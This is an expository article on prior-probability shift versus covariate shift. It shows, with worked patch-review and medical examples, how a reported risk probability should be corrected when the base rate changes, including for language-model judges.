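# Prior-probability shift in machine-learned risk estimates: when a changed base rate should change the reported probability

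## Risk estimates, base rates and evidence

A risk model uses evidence about a case to estimate the probability that the case will turn out badly. Hospitals use such models to estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, and software teams use them to estimate the chance that a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) will fail its tests. The estimate depends partly on the evidence and partly on the base rate, the share of cases of that kind that turn out badly, which medicine calls prevalence. The base rate can change, for example when a clinic starts taking referrals from other hospitals or a team switches to a better code generator. Prior-probability shift is the special case in which the base rate changes but the distribution of evidence within each outcome group, good or bad, stays the same.

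### Counting a thousand patches

Suppose half of all patches fail, and an automated reviewer flags 80% of the patches that fail and 20% of those that pass. The counts for 1,000 patches are as follows.

| | Fails | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 flagged patches in the top row, 400 fail, so a flagged patch fails with probability 400/500, or .80. For an unflagged patch, the probability is 100/500, or .20.

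The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of failing cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of passing cases that it leaves unflagged. Both are .80 here. The prior is the probability of failure before anyone considers the evidence on the particular patch, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. People usually set the prior equal to the base rate, here .50. The base rate is a fact about a population that one could in principle establish by counting, while the prior is a number used in a calculation and can be wrong.

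The posterior equals the sensitivity here only because half the patches fail and the reviewer errs equally often in both directions. Sensitivity is the probability of a flag given a failure, while the posterior is the probability of a failure given a flag. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016) has an example where the two differ widely. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a blood test comes back positive for 99.5% of the sick and 0.5% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people tested, the one sick person will almost certainly test positive, but so will about five healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has about a one in six chance of being sick.

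The patch example simplifies a real experiment. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial language models to review 720 patches written for 360 issues in public code repositories. For each issue they kept one patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed, so the 50% failure rate was set by the design and doesn't indicate how often patches fail in ordinary use. In some conditions the reviewer also saw a card reading WARNING or CLEAR, with a stated reliability. A card with a reliability of .80 is equivalent to the flag in the table. The study's actual warning signal came from another model and was much weaker, with a sensitivity of .545 and a specificity of .650 on the test patches. By the same count, a warning from that model raises the probability of failure from .50 to only about .61.

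### Bayes' theorem, odds and log-odds

The count divides the patches that are both flagged and failing by all the flagged patches. Write F for "the patch fails" and E for the evidence, and read the upright bar as "given". In proportions, the same division is

P(F | E) = P(E | F) P(F) / [ P(E | F) P(F) + P(E | not F) P(not F) ].

This is Bayes' theorem. For the example, it gives (.80 × .50) / (.80 × .50 + .20 × .50) = .40/.50 = .80.

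The denominator is the overall rate at which the reviewer raises flags, which is easy to mistake for the failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same expression to show that an imperfect judge's share of positive verdicts depends on both the true share and the judge's errors, and concludes that the two shares agree only when the judge is perfect. That is slightly too strong, because errors can cancel. The reviewer above flags exactly half the patches, which matches the true failure rate, but gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong.

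The theorem becomes simpler in terms of odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of .80 corresponds to odds of 4, or four to one. Write Bayes' theorem once for failing and once for passing, divide the first equation by the second, and the shared denominator cancels:

P(F | E) / P(not F | E) = [ P(F) / P(not F) ] × [ P(E | F) / P(E | not F) ],

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the case fails than if it passes. For a flag it is sensitivity/(1 − specificity), here .80/.20 = 4. For the absence of a flag it is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, here .20/.80 = 1/4. Prior odds of 1 times a likelihood ratio of 4 give posterior odds of 4, which is the .80 of the table again. What the odds form adds is a clean separation. The base rate enters through the prior odds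 alone, and the likelihood ratio compares how failing patches look with how passing patches look, whatever the number of each.

Alan Turing reached the same rule by the same kind of counting in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (written during the Second World War; typeset edition 2015). In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. Turing added that these figures were no doubt hopelessly inaccurate. For a man who died in bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1/4 and the likelihood ratio, which Turing called the "factor", is (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3. The posterior odds are therefore 2/3, a probability of .40. Two further facts, that the man's father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, have factors of 2.4 and 10. Multiplying the odds by both factors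 gives 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

A codebreaker might have thousands of such factors to multiply, so Turing took logarithms and added them up. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It is 0 at p = .50, positive above and negative below, and on this scale the theorem is a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio.

The flag adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the prior log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1.39 convert to a probability of .80. A missing flag adds −1.39 and gives .20. If a second reviewer of the same quality also flags the patch, the total is 2.77 and the probability of failure is about .94. Adding the two scores is valid only if, as Turing spelled out, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both among the cases where the theory is true and among the cases where it is false. Two reviewers built on the same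 language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, and adding their scores would count one piece of evidence twice.

### Calibration

A reported probability is useful for decisions to the extent that it matches how often the event happens. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines calibration as agreement between a model's estimated risks and the observed proportions of events. A reviewer that reports a .80 risk of failure for every flagged patch in the table and .20 for every unflagged one is calibrated, because 80% of the first group and 20% of the second fail. A reviewer that reports .50 for every patch is also calibrated, although its reports don't separate good patches from bad ones. The ability to rank cases by risk is a separate property, which statisticians call discrimination.

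Calibration compares a score with the proportion observed in a particular set of cases, so a score can be calibrated only for a stated population and period. Van Calster and colleagues describe how much populations can differ even when the patients nominally meet the same criteria. In one study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere.

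EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The model ranked patients about as well as before, so someone who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. More than the base rate had changed. Patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised the predictions, while better anaesthesia and surgery probably lowered the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics.

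### The base rate inside a trained classifier

A classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes, gets its prior from the training data. During training its outputs move towards the share of failures among training cases with similar evidence. That share is a posterior, so it already includes the training data's base rate. A classifier trained on the 1,000 patches in the table would report .80 for a flagged patch, but a user who saw only the .80 could not tell how much of it was due to the base rate and how much to the evidence. The same number would result from worthless evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1) in a population where 80% of patches fail, or from very strong evidence (a likelihood ratio of 36) where 10% do.

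The standard illustration is the case-control study. Most diseases are rare, so a random sample of the public would contain few patients. Researchers therefore recruit by outcome, for example half patients and half healthy controls. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that a classifier trained on such data gives posteriors that rely on a prior of .50, which the researchers chose and which probably doesn't match the prevalence in any population where the classifier will be used. That prevalence is typically unknown.

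In logistic regression, which adds up weighted pieces of evidence on the log-odds scale, the base rate affects the intercept, or constant term. Recruiting by outcome shifts only the intercept, by the logarithm of the ratio of the two sampling rates, and leaves the weights on the evidence unchanged (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). Collecting more data in the same way does not help to undo the shift, because case-control data alone determine neither the original intercept nor the proportion of cases in the population, so that information has to come from another source (*Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data*, 2024).

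Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained logistic models of ovarian cancer risk on data from 2,695 patients, 19% of whom had a malignant tumour. They then retrained the models on data rebalanced to 50% malignant, a common practice in machine learning when one class is rare. On 674 other patients, the rebalanced models ranked cases no better than the original models and badly overestimated the risk. Their log-odds had to be lowered by between 1.32 and 1.50 to match the outcomes. The log-odds of 50% and 19% differ by 1.44, so the artificial base rate explains roughly all of the error. The models trained on the original data needed a correction of at most about 0.06.

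A built-in prior can also overwhelm good evidence. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, consider software that identifies the language of a text. If English makes up 40% of all texts and a rare language makes up one in a million, the prior odds favour English by 400,000 to 1. A text that is 100 times more probable under the rare language reduces those odds to 4,000 to 1, so the software still labels it English. That is a poor answer on a forum where people write the rare language every day. Dent and colleagues argue that the difficulty is deciding whether the prior should represent the world's texts or the texts in the place where the software runs. Existing systems mostly fix the prior at training time.

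### Language-model judges

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to assess a piece of work. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes one as a powerful model paired with judging instructions in a prompt. The judge may give a verdict such as "accept", a score, a ranking or, as the patch reviewers of Kudum and colleagues do, a probability.

The hidden base rate is a harder problem with such a judge than in a case-control study, where the researcher at least knows that half the sample were patients. A general-purpose language model usually learns about failing code from a vast mixture of text and later rounds of training, rather than from one labelled set of patches whose failure rate somebody could look up. Developers disclose little about either the text or the later training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which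 scores AI companies on disclosure, found them most opaque about training data and computing power, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The prompt may not state a base rate either. In one condition, Kudum and colleagues gave no failure rate and asked only for a failure probability and a short rationale, so any prior behind the answer came from the model.

Researchers can try to infer the prior from behaviour. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4, a 2023 model, a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, repeating this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. If the model draws each answer from its Bayesian posterior, the predictions converge to its prior over lifespans. The resulting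 priors resembled those of human subjects. However, the method depends on the model answering in this Bayesian way, because a judge whose answers follow no consistent rule doesn't have a single prior.

A sentence in the prompt may not override the assumptions a model already has. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges of whether a request is safe. The judges mostly kept applying their existing standard of what is unsafe when the instructions defined it differently. The experiment changed definitions but not failure rates, so it gives reason to suspect, but does not show, that a failure rate stated in the prompt would also have too little effect.

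Suppose the team from the first example switches to a better code generator, which lowers the share of patches that fail from 50% to 10%. The reviewer still flags 80% of the failing patches and 20% of the passing ones. It flags a new patch and, as before, reports a probability of failure of .80. Should that probability change?

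## Prior-probability shift and covariate shift

The probability that a flagged patch fails should fall to about .31. Of the next 1,000 patches, 100 fail, and the reviewer flags 80 of them. The other 900 pass, and the reviewer flags 180 of those. So 80 of the 260 flagged patches fail, a proportion of .308. This calculation uses the new failure rate and assumes that the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are still .80. A team that hasn't run the tests yet may not know the new failure rate or whether that assumption holds. It sees only that the share of patches the reviewer flags has dropped from .50 to .26, and a different change in the patches could have produced the same drop.

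### Two explanations for fewer flags

Suppose the new generator simply produces fewer patches of the kind that the reviewer flags, while flagged patches still fail 80% of the time and unflagged patches 20% of the time. Then 208 of the 260 flagged patches fail, and so do 148 of the 740 unflagged ones. The failure rate is .356, and .80 is still the right number for a flagged patch. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of evidence changes but the probability of failure given the evidence does not. ("Covariates" is the statistician's word for the evidence that goes into a prediction.)

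| | Before | After prior-probability shift | After covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patches flagged | .50 | .26 | .26 |
| Failure rate | .50 | .10 | .356 |
| Probability that a flagged patch fails | .80 | .308 | .80 |
| Probability that an unflagged patch fails | .20 | .027 | .20 |
| Sensitivity | .80 | .80 | .584 |
| Specificity | .80 | .80 | .919 |

Under covariate shift, the sensitivity falls to .584 even though the reviewer has not changed, because fewer patches are flagged and a larger share of the failures is among the unflagged ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag rises from 4 to about 7.2, which exactly offsets the fall in the prior odds, so the posterior stays at .80.

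Covariate shift also implies that the failure rate falls less, by .144 instead of .40. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) illustrates the same flattening with bell-shaped distributions of evidence. If the true change is a prior-probability shift, an analyst who assumes covariate shift will underestimate how far the base rate has moved.

Collecting more unlabelled patches, meaning patches with no test results, would measure the .26 more precisely but would not settle the choice. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the old population and the exact mix of evidence in the new one, no one could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new population without an assumption that fixes the probability of each outcome given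 the evidence. Covariate shift and prior-probability shift are two such assumptions, and a method built on either will generally give wrong answers when the other holds. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar limit for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, someone has to collect labels from the new population unless they assume some link between the two populations.

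In the patch example, a few labels would be enough to tell the two shifts apart. If the team runs the tests on 50 flagged patches, it should see about 15 failures under prior-probability shift and about 40 under covariate shift. Overall accuracy would not distinguish them, because the errors are symmetrical and the flags are right for 800 of 1,000 patches in both cases.

The flag rate alone can sometimes rule out a pure prior-probability shift. A reviewer that flags 80% of failing patches and 20% of passing ones will flag between 20% and 80% of any mixture of the two, so a drop to 10% would mean something besides the failure rate had changed.

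### Definitions

Write Y for the outcome, failing or passing, and X for the evidence, here a flag or no flag. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the share of cases with each combination of evidence and outcome. There are two ways to factorise it:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y) = P(X) P(Y | X).

The product P(Y) P(X | Y) first divides the patches into failing and passing, then splits each group by the share flagged. The product P(X) P(Y | X) first divides them into flagged and unflagged, then splits each group by the share that fail. For any one population, the two products give the same table of counts. The choice between them matters when the population changes and one has to decide which factor stays the same.

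The source population, S, supplied the data for training or calibrating the model, and the target population, T, is the one where people use it. The definitions are then:

- Prior-probability shift: P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y), while P_S(X | Y) = P_T(X | Y).
- Covariate shift: P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), while P_S(Y | X) = P_T(Y | X).

Each definition covers two of the four distributions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that researchers often say nothing about the other two. Outside special cases, those two behave as follows.

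| | Base rate, P(Y) | Evidence within each class, P(X given Y) | Mix of evidence, P(X) | Probability of failure given the evidence, P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-probability shift | changes | stays fixed | changes | changes |
| Covariate shift | usually changes | changes | changes | stays fixed |

People most often get the top right entry wrong. When the base rate changes, the probability of failure given the evidence changes too, even if nothing about what makes a patch fail has changed. González and colleagues describe a program that learns to recognise handwritten digits from decimal numbers and then has to read binary ones. The zeros and ones look the same as before. They first treat the probability of each digit given its image as unchanged, then conclude that a new base rate does change it. The conclusion is right because an ambiguous stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 in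 a decimal number can't be a 7 in a binary one.

If both conditional distributions, P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), stay fixed, then normally nothing has changed at all. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, rearranged:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio.

If P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) are both fixed, then so are the likelihood ratio and posterior odds for every piece of evidence. The prior odds are the posterior odds divided by the likelihood ratio, so they are fixed too. For instance, if a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 and flagged patches have posterior odds of 4, the prior odds must be 1. The base rate P(Y) therefore stays the same, and so does the joint distribution, since P(Y) and P(X | Y) together determine it.

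The division fails when the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, which happens when the evidence is conclusive. A reviewer that runs the tests itself will correctly report a probability of 0 or 1 at any failure rate. The base rate can then change while both conditional distributions stay fixed, so the change is both a prior-probability shift and a covariate shift. González and colleagues give the example of a measurement whose values for the two classes never overlap, and they exclude it by requiring that P(X | Y) change under covariate shift. The exception applies only when all the evidence is conclusive, because one ambiguous kind of evidence is enough to determine the prior odds.

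At the opposite extreme, if the evidence is worthless, a change in the failure rate leaves no trace in it.

### The causal criterion

Unlabelled data can't show which shift has occurred, so the choice between them has to come from knowledge of how the cases arise. Amos Storkey's 2009 chapter *When Training and Test Sets Are Different* connected each shift with a direction of causation, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues set out the reasoning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). They assume that a change in how often a cause occurs gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism by which it produces its effect, and vice versa.

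If the outcome causes the evidence, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and a change in P(Y) should not affect it. This is prior-probability shift. Schölkopf and colleagues again use the example of handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. If the evidence causes the outcome, the mechanism is P(Y | X), and a change in P(X) should not affect it. This is covariate shift. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences, which vary between species although the splicing machinery is probably much the same. They call predicting effects from causes causal, and predicting causes from effects anticausal.

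The independence assumption is plausible for many natural mechanisms but not guaranteed, and Schölkopf and colleagues analyze only one cause and one effect with no hidden factor behind both. Their analysis also leaves some cases unresolved. For example, if the evidence causes the outcome and we learn only that failures have become rarer, either the mix of evidence or the mechanism could have changed. They mark the assumption needed here as "not clear".

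Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a practical test of causal direction, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The same photograph of a skin lesion can be labelled with a biopsy result or with a dermatologist's visual grading. Editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result, since the disease causes the lesion's appearance, so predicting that result is anticausal. Predicting the visual grading is causal because an edit could change it.

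Some classifications are debatable. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, treat credit card fraud as a case in which the evidence determines the outcome, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally say that the theft of the card causes the odd purchases. Which description fits depends largely on whether the label records the theft or a bank's judgement of the transactions.

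In code review, the type of shift to expect depends on whether the model's input is the patch or the reviewer's flag. Editing a patch can change whether it fails its tests, so the patch is a cause of the outcome, which suggests covariate shift. Deleting the flag doesn't change the test result, since both are consequences of the patch. Castro and colleagues note that researchers often treat such common-cause cases like anticausal ones, which suggests prior-probability shift.

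### An outbreak, harder issues and a balanced benchmark

An outbreak is a textbook case of prior-probability shift. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of researchers who collect one set of data at the start of an outbreak and another after preventive measures have taken effect. The share of infected people differs between the two, but the symptoms of an infected person stay much the same. Suppose that in a quiet month 5% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and that 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever. A patient with a fever is then infected with probability .30. If the infected share rises to 30% during an epidemic, that probability rises to .77, but a doctor who assumed covariate shift would still report .30.

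Even in this example, which definition fits depends on the evidence in the patient's record. The record might include recent contact with an infected person, which is a cause of infection, not a symptom. If a vaccine made the illness milder, the symptoms of infected people would change along with their number, and the shift might fit neither definition.

Now suppose a team gives its patch generator harder issues. Difficulty helps to cause failure, while a reviewer's flag is more like an effect of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) analyses such mixtures of causes and effects by writing the joint distribution as P(causes) P(Y | causes) P(effects | Y) and letting only P(causes) change between populations. Say that 70% of patches for hard issues and 30% of patches for easy ones fail, and that the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are .80 for both. Increasing the share of hard issues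 from half to three quarters then raises the failure rate from .50 to .60.

Someone who sees only the flag should raise the probability that a flagged patch fails from .80 to .857. The base rate has changed while sensitivity and specificity have not, so this is prior-probability shift. If they also see how hard the issue is, they should keep the same estimates. A flagged patch still fails with probability .90 if the issue is hard and .63 if it is easy, so this is covariate shift. The same change therefore fits both definitions, depending on what counts as the evidence. A reviewer that has already accounted for difficulty and then raises its estimate because failures have become more common counts the difficulty twice.

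Tasche proves more generally that prior-probability shift always still holds after some of the evidence is discarded. If failing patches as a whole look the way they did before the shift, so does any summary of them, such as a flag, and the same is true of passing patches. Covariate shift carries over reliably only if the remaining evidence gives the same probability of failure as the full evidence did. In the example, the flag without the difficulty does not meet this condition.

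This limits what the causal criterion can settle for code review. The text of a patch, together with the repository and the tests, fully determines the outcome unless the tests are unreliable. Given all of that, the correct probability is always 0 or 1 and the base rate is irrelevant. But a reviewer that reads a patch without running it forms only a partial impression of whether it works, so the base rate still matters. Whether that impression obeys prior-probability shift depends on whether it is equally reliable on the new patches, which has to be measured. If the reviewer misses more faults in hard issues, for example, its sensitivity will fall as the issues get harder.

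Moving from a class-balanced benchmark to the original data can be a prior-probability shift whether the evidence causes the outcome or the outcome causes the evidence. Suppose 10% of the patches in a stream fail, and researchers build a benchmark by drawing equal numbers of failing and passing patches at random. This changes the base rate but not the distribution of evidence within each class, so moving from the benchmark to the stream is a prior-probability shift. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) use this kind of sampling by class as their example of the shift in *Shift Happens*. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how selection that depends only on the evidence, such as keeping only patches above a certain length, can produce covariate shift.

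Random sampling within each class is also the usual way to simulate prior-probability shift when testing methods for estimating class shares. González and colleagues describe this procedure and add that, outside such experiments, a fixed P(X | Y) is hard to achieve or verify.

The benchmark of Kudum, Corbett and colleagues has one passing and one failing patch per issue, so it includes only issues with at least one patch of each kind. This excludes issues that every attempt solved and issues that none did, so the patches in each class are not quite a random sample of that class. The failing patches probably differ from those in an ordinary stream, and moving between the benchmark and such a stream would change more than the base rate.

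### Names for the shifts

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the vocabulary and found half a dozen names for training and test data following different distributions. They recommended "dataset shift". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most authors required P(Y | X) to stay fixed, but one paper defined the term by a change in P(Y | X). Their proposed terminology is now widely used, though other names are still in use.

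| Term | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | P(X, Y), in any way | nothing in particular | distribution shift |
| Prior-probability shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | label shift, target shift, prior shift, prevalence shift |
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | population drift |
| Concept shift, where evidence causes the outcome | P(Y given X) | P(X) | concept drift |
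| Concept shift, where the outcome causes the evidence | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | conditional shift |

Concept shift would occur if the team added stricter tests. The same patches would arrive, but some that used to pass would now fail. Some authors use the term for any change in P(Y | X), which makes prior-probability shift a kind of concept shift.

"Label shift" is a common term in machine learning. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) motivated it with the example of diseases causing symptoms in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) calls it "target (label) shift", where "target" means the variable to predict, not the target population. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) adds "generalized target shift" for changes in both P(Y) and P(X | Y). Castro and colleagues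 prefer "prevalence shift", which is probably the clearest name for medical readers.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift as possible only where the evidence causes the outcome, and prior-probability shift only where the outcome causes the evidence. Tasche defines both by the probabilities alone. Tasche's definitions seem preferable, because the balanced benchmark has all the mathematical properties of prior-probability shift even though patches cause their test results.

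A definition of prior-probability shift that mentions only the base rate is too loose. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) contrasts covariate shift with "semantic shift", which it defines as any change in P(Y). The covariate shift in the patch example would also count as semantic shift under that definition, since the failure rate fell from .50 to .356.

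The paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues describes prior-probability shift inconsistently. Its formal definition, which is correct, keeps P(X | Y) fixed, but the list in its conclusion keeps P(Y | X) fixed. A reader who relied on the list would wrongly leave a flagged patch's reported probability at .80 when the failure rate fell to 10%.

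## How a reported probability should respond to a new base rate

The .31 for a flagged patch came from counting flags and failures among 1,000 patches. The same answer follows from the reported .80, the old base rate of .50 and the new one of .10, as long as the distribution of evidence within each class has stayed the same. This calculation doesn't require the reviewer's sensitivity or specificity.

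### Deriving the correction

Saerens and colleagues begin with Bayes' theorem in the source population, rearranged to isolate the part that a prior-probability shift leaves alone:

P_S(X | Y) = P_S(Y | X) P_S(X) / P_S(Y).

The target population obeys the same equation with its own quantities:

P_T(X | Y) = P_T(Y | X) P_T(X) / P_T(Y).

Under prior-probability shift the two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too. Solving for the new posterior gives

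P_T(Y | X) = [ P_S(X) / P_T(X) ] × [ P_T(Y) / P_S(Y) ] × P_S(Y | X).

The ratio P_S(X)/P_T(X) is the same for failing and passing because it depends only on the evidence. It doesn't have to be known in advance, because the new probabilities of failing and passing must add up to 1. The correction therefore multiplies each class's old posterior by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior, then divides each product by their sum.

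For a flagged patch, the weight for failing is .80 × .10/.50 = .16 and the weight for passing is .20 × .90/.50 = .36. These sum to .52, so the new probability of failing is .16/.52 = .308. The sum also equals the new flag rate divided by the old one, .26/.50. The flag rate should therefore fall to 52% of its old value, and a team that sees a very different fall has reason to doubt that only the base rate changed.

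In 2002, Saerens and colleagues called the formula well known. Elkan proved the two-class version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) cites a textbook that dates the special case for logistic regression to 1979 or earlier.

Scaling every probability by one factor is simpler than using the correction formula, but it can give the wrong probabilities even when their average is right. On the new patches, the uncorrected reports of .80 and .20 average .356, so multiplying them all by .281 brings the average down to the correct .10. But a flagged patch then gets .22 and an unflagged one .056, when the true figures are .31 and .027. Tasche points out that many transformations match a given new base rate, so determining the corrected probabilities also requires an assumption about the type of shift. Scaling can also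 produce probabilities above 1 when the base rate rises, which is one reason the correction formula is popular with analysts who estimate borrowers' risk of default.

### The same move in log-odds for every case

If we divide the equation for failing by the equation for passing, the unknown ratio cancels:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

When the base rate falls from .50 to .10, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so every patch's odds of failing are divided by nine. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

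new log-odds = old log-odds + (new prior log-odds − old prior log-odds).

Here the bracketed term is ln(1/9), or −2.20, regardless of the evidence on the patch. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared language models with an ideal observer that makes this adjustment when told a new base rate, and found that some models adjusted too little and others too much.

| Report at a base rate of .50 | Log-odds | Log-odds minus 2.20 | Corrected for a base rate of .10 | Fall in probability |
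|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 2.94 | 0.75 | .68 | .27 |
| .80 | 1.39 | −0.81 | .31 | .49 |
| .50 | 0 | −2.20 | .10 | .40 |
| .20 | −1.39 | −3.58 | .027 | .17 |
| .05 | −2.94 | −5.14 | .006 | .04 |

The falls in probability differ because the log-odds scale stretches the ends of the probability scale. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1−p) times that change, or a quarter of it at .50 but less than a twentieth at .95 or .05. The largest possible fall in this example is from .75 to .25, which are equally far from .50. At the low end, probabilities and odds are nearly equal, so the correction divides the probability itself by almost nine.

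A perfect judge reports 1 for every patch that will fail and 0 for every patch that will pass, and these reports should not change when the base rate does. The corresponding odds are infinite or zero, so dividing them by nine leaves them unchanged. This is another case of the exception for conclusive evidence, like the reviewer that runs the tests.

If a judge reports 0 or 1 without conclusive evidence, correcting for a new base rate can't repair the mistake. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, asked language models for the probability that a large wildfire would start at a given place on a given day. With only the basic prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability of 0 in 44 of 386 cases. Fires started in six of those 44, and no new base rate would raise their estimates above 0. Rounding causes a milder version of this problem. A report printed as .99 could stand for anything from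 .985 to .995, and after the fall in the base rate those two values become .88 and .96.

The correction never changes the order of the cases, so measures of how well a model ranks them stay the same, as Tasche notes. It can, however, change how many cases fall on each side of a cut-off. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on medical data with equal numbers in each class, then tested them on samples where one class made up 20%. Correcting with the true base rate raised the share of correct classifications from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. They had created the new base rate by leaving out cases of one class, so the assumption behind the formula held by design in these tests.

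### Errors in the score and in the old prior

The correction assumes that the reported probability is calibrated in the source population, but the judge doesn't have to use all the available evidence. If prior-probability shift holds for the evidence, it also holds for any summary of it, including the report, so the report can replace X in the derivation.

Suppose the reviewer is overconfident and reports .95 for flagged patches, of which 80% fail in the source population, an error of .15. After the correction, it reports .68 where the right answer is .31, an error of .37. In log-odds the error is 1.56 both before and after, since the correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of the reported and right probabilities. A judge can therefore look tolerably calibrated on a balanced benchmark and be badly wrong after a correct adjustment for a rare outcome.

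*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) first recalibrates the scores on labelled source data and then applies the prior correction. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method for neural networks, divides every log-odds in the two-class case by the same number to make the probabilities less extreme. A probability of .50 stays at .50, so the method can't fix a classifier whose probabilities are all too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) reviews evidence that temperature scaling alone prepares scores poorly for prior correction, but prepares them well when a constant is added for each class.

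A wrong old prior biases every corrected probability in the same direction. Suppose a team assumes that its reviewer learned from data with a 50% failure rate when the true rate was 20%. To adjust for a new base rate of 10%, the team subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds when it should subtract 0.81, so a reported probability of .80 becomes .31 instead of .64. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, remark that the true ratios of new to old priors are never known exactly in practice.

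### A judge's unstated prior

Nobody can look up the base rate behind a general-purpose language model's reported probabilities, but one can estimate the base rate that would make them right. That base rate is the model's unstated prior.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, approximate a judge's old prior by its average report on unlabelled cases, because a calibrated judge's average report equals the base rate. This works if the cases come from a population where the judge is calibrated, but that is usually in doubt. For example, a reviewer with an unstated prior of .10 reports .308 for flagged patches and .027 for unflagged ones. On the balanced benchmark, where half the patches are flagged, its average report is .167. A team that took .167 as the old prior would correct the .308 to only .69, although 80% of the flagged patches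 fail.

Labelled cases give a better estimate. The method is to look for one constant, a, such that

log-odds of failure = reported log-odds + a

fits the outcomes. Statisticians would describe this as a logistic regression in which only the intercept is free. The best-fitting a is the one that makes the average corrected probability equal to the observed share of failures. The unstated prior then follows by subtraction:

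log-odds of the unstated prior = log-odds of the labelled sample's failure rate − a.

On the balanced benchmark, adding 2.20 to the log-odds turns .308 and .027 into .80 and .20, which average .50, the benchmark's base rate. The judge's unstated prior therefore has log-odds of 0 − 2.20, a probability of .10. Estimating this prior doesn't take many labels. With 50 failing and 50 passing patches, the estimate would usually fall between about .08 and .13, provided that a single constant describes the judge's error.

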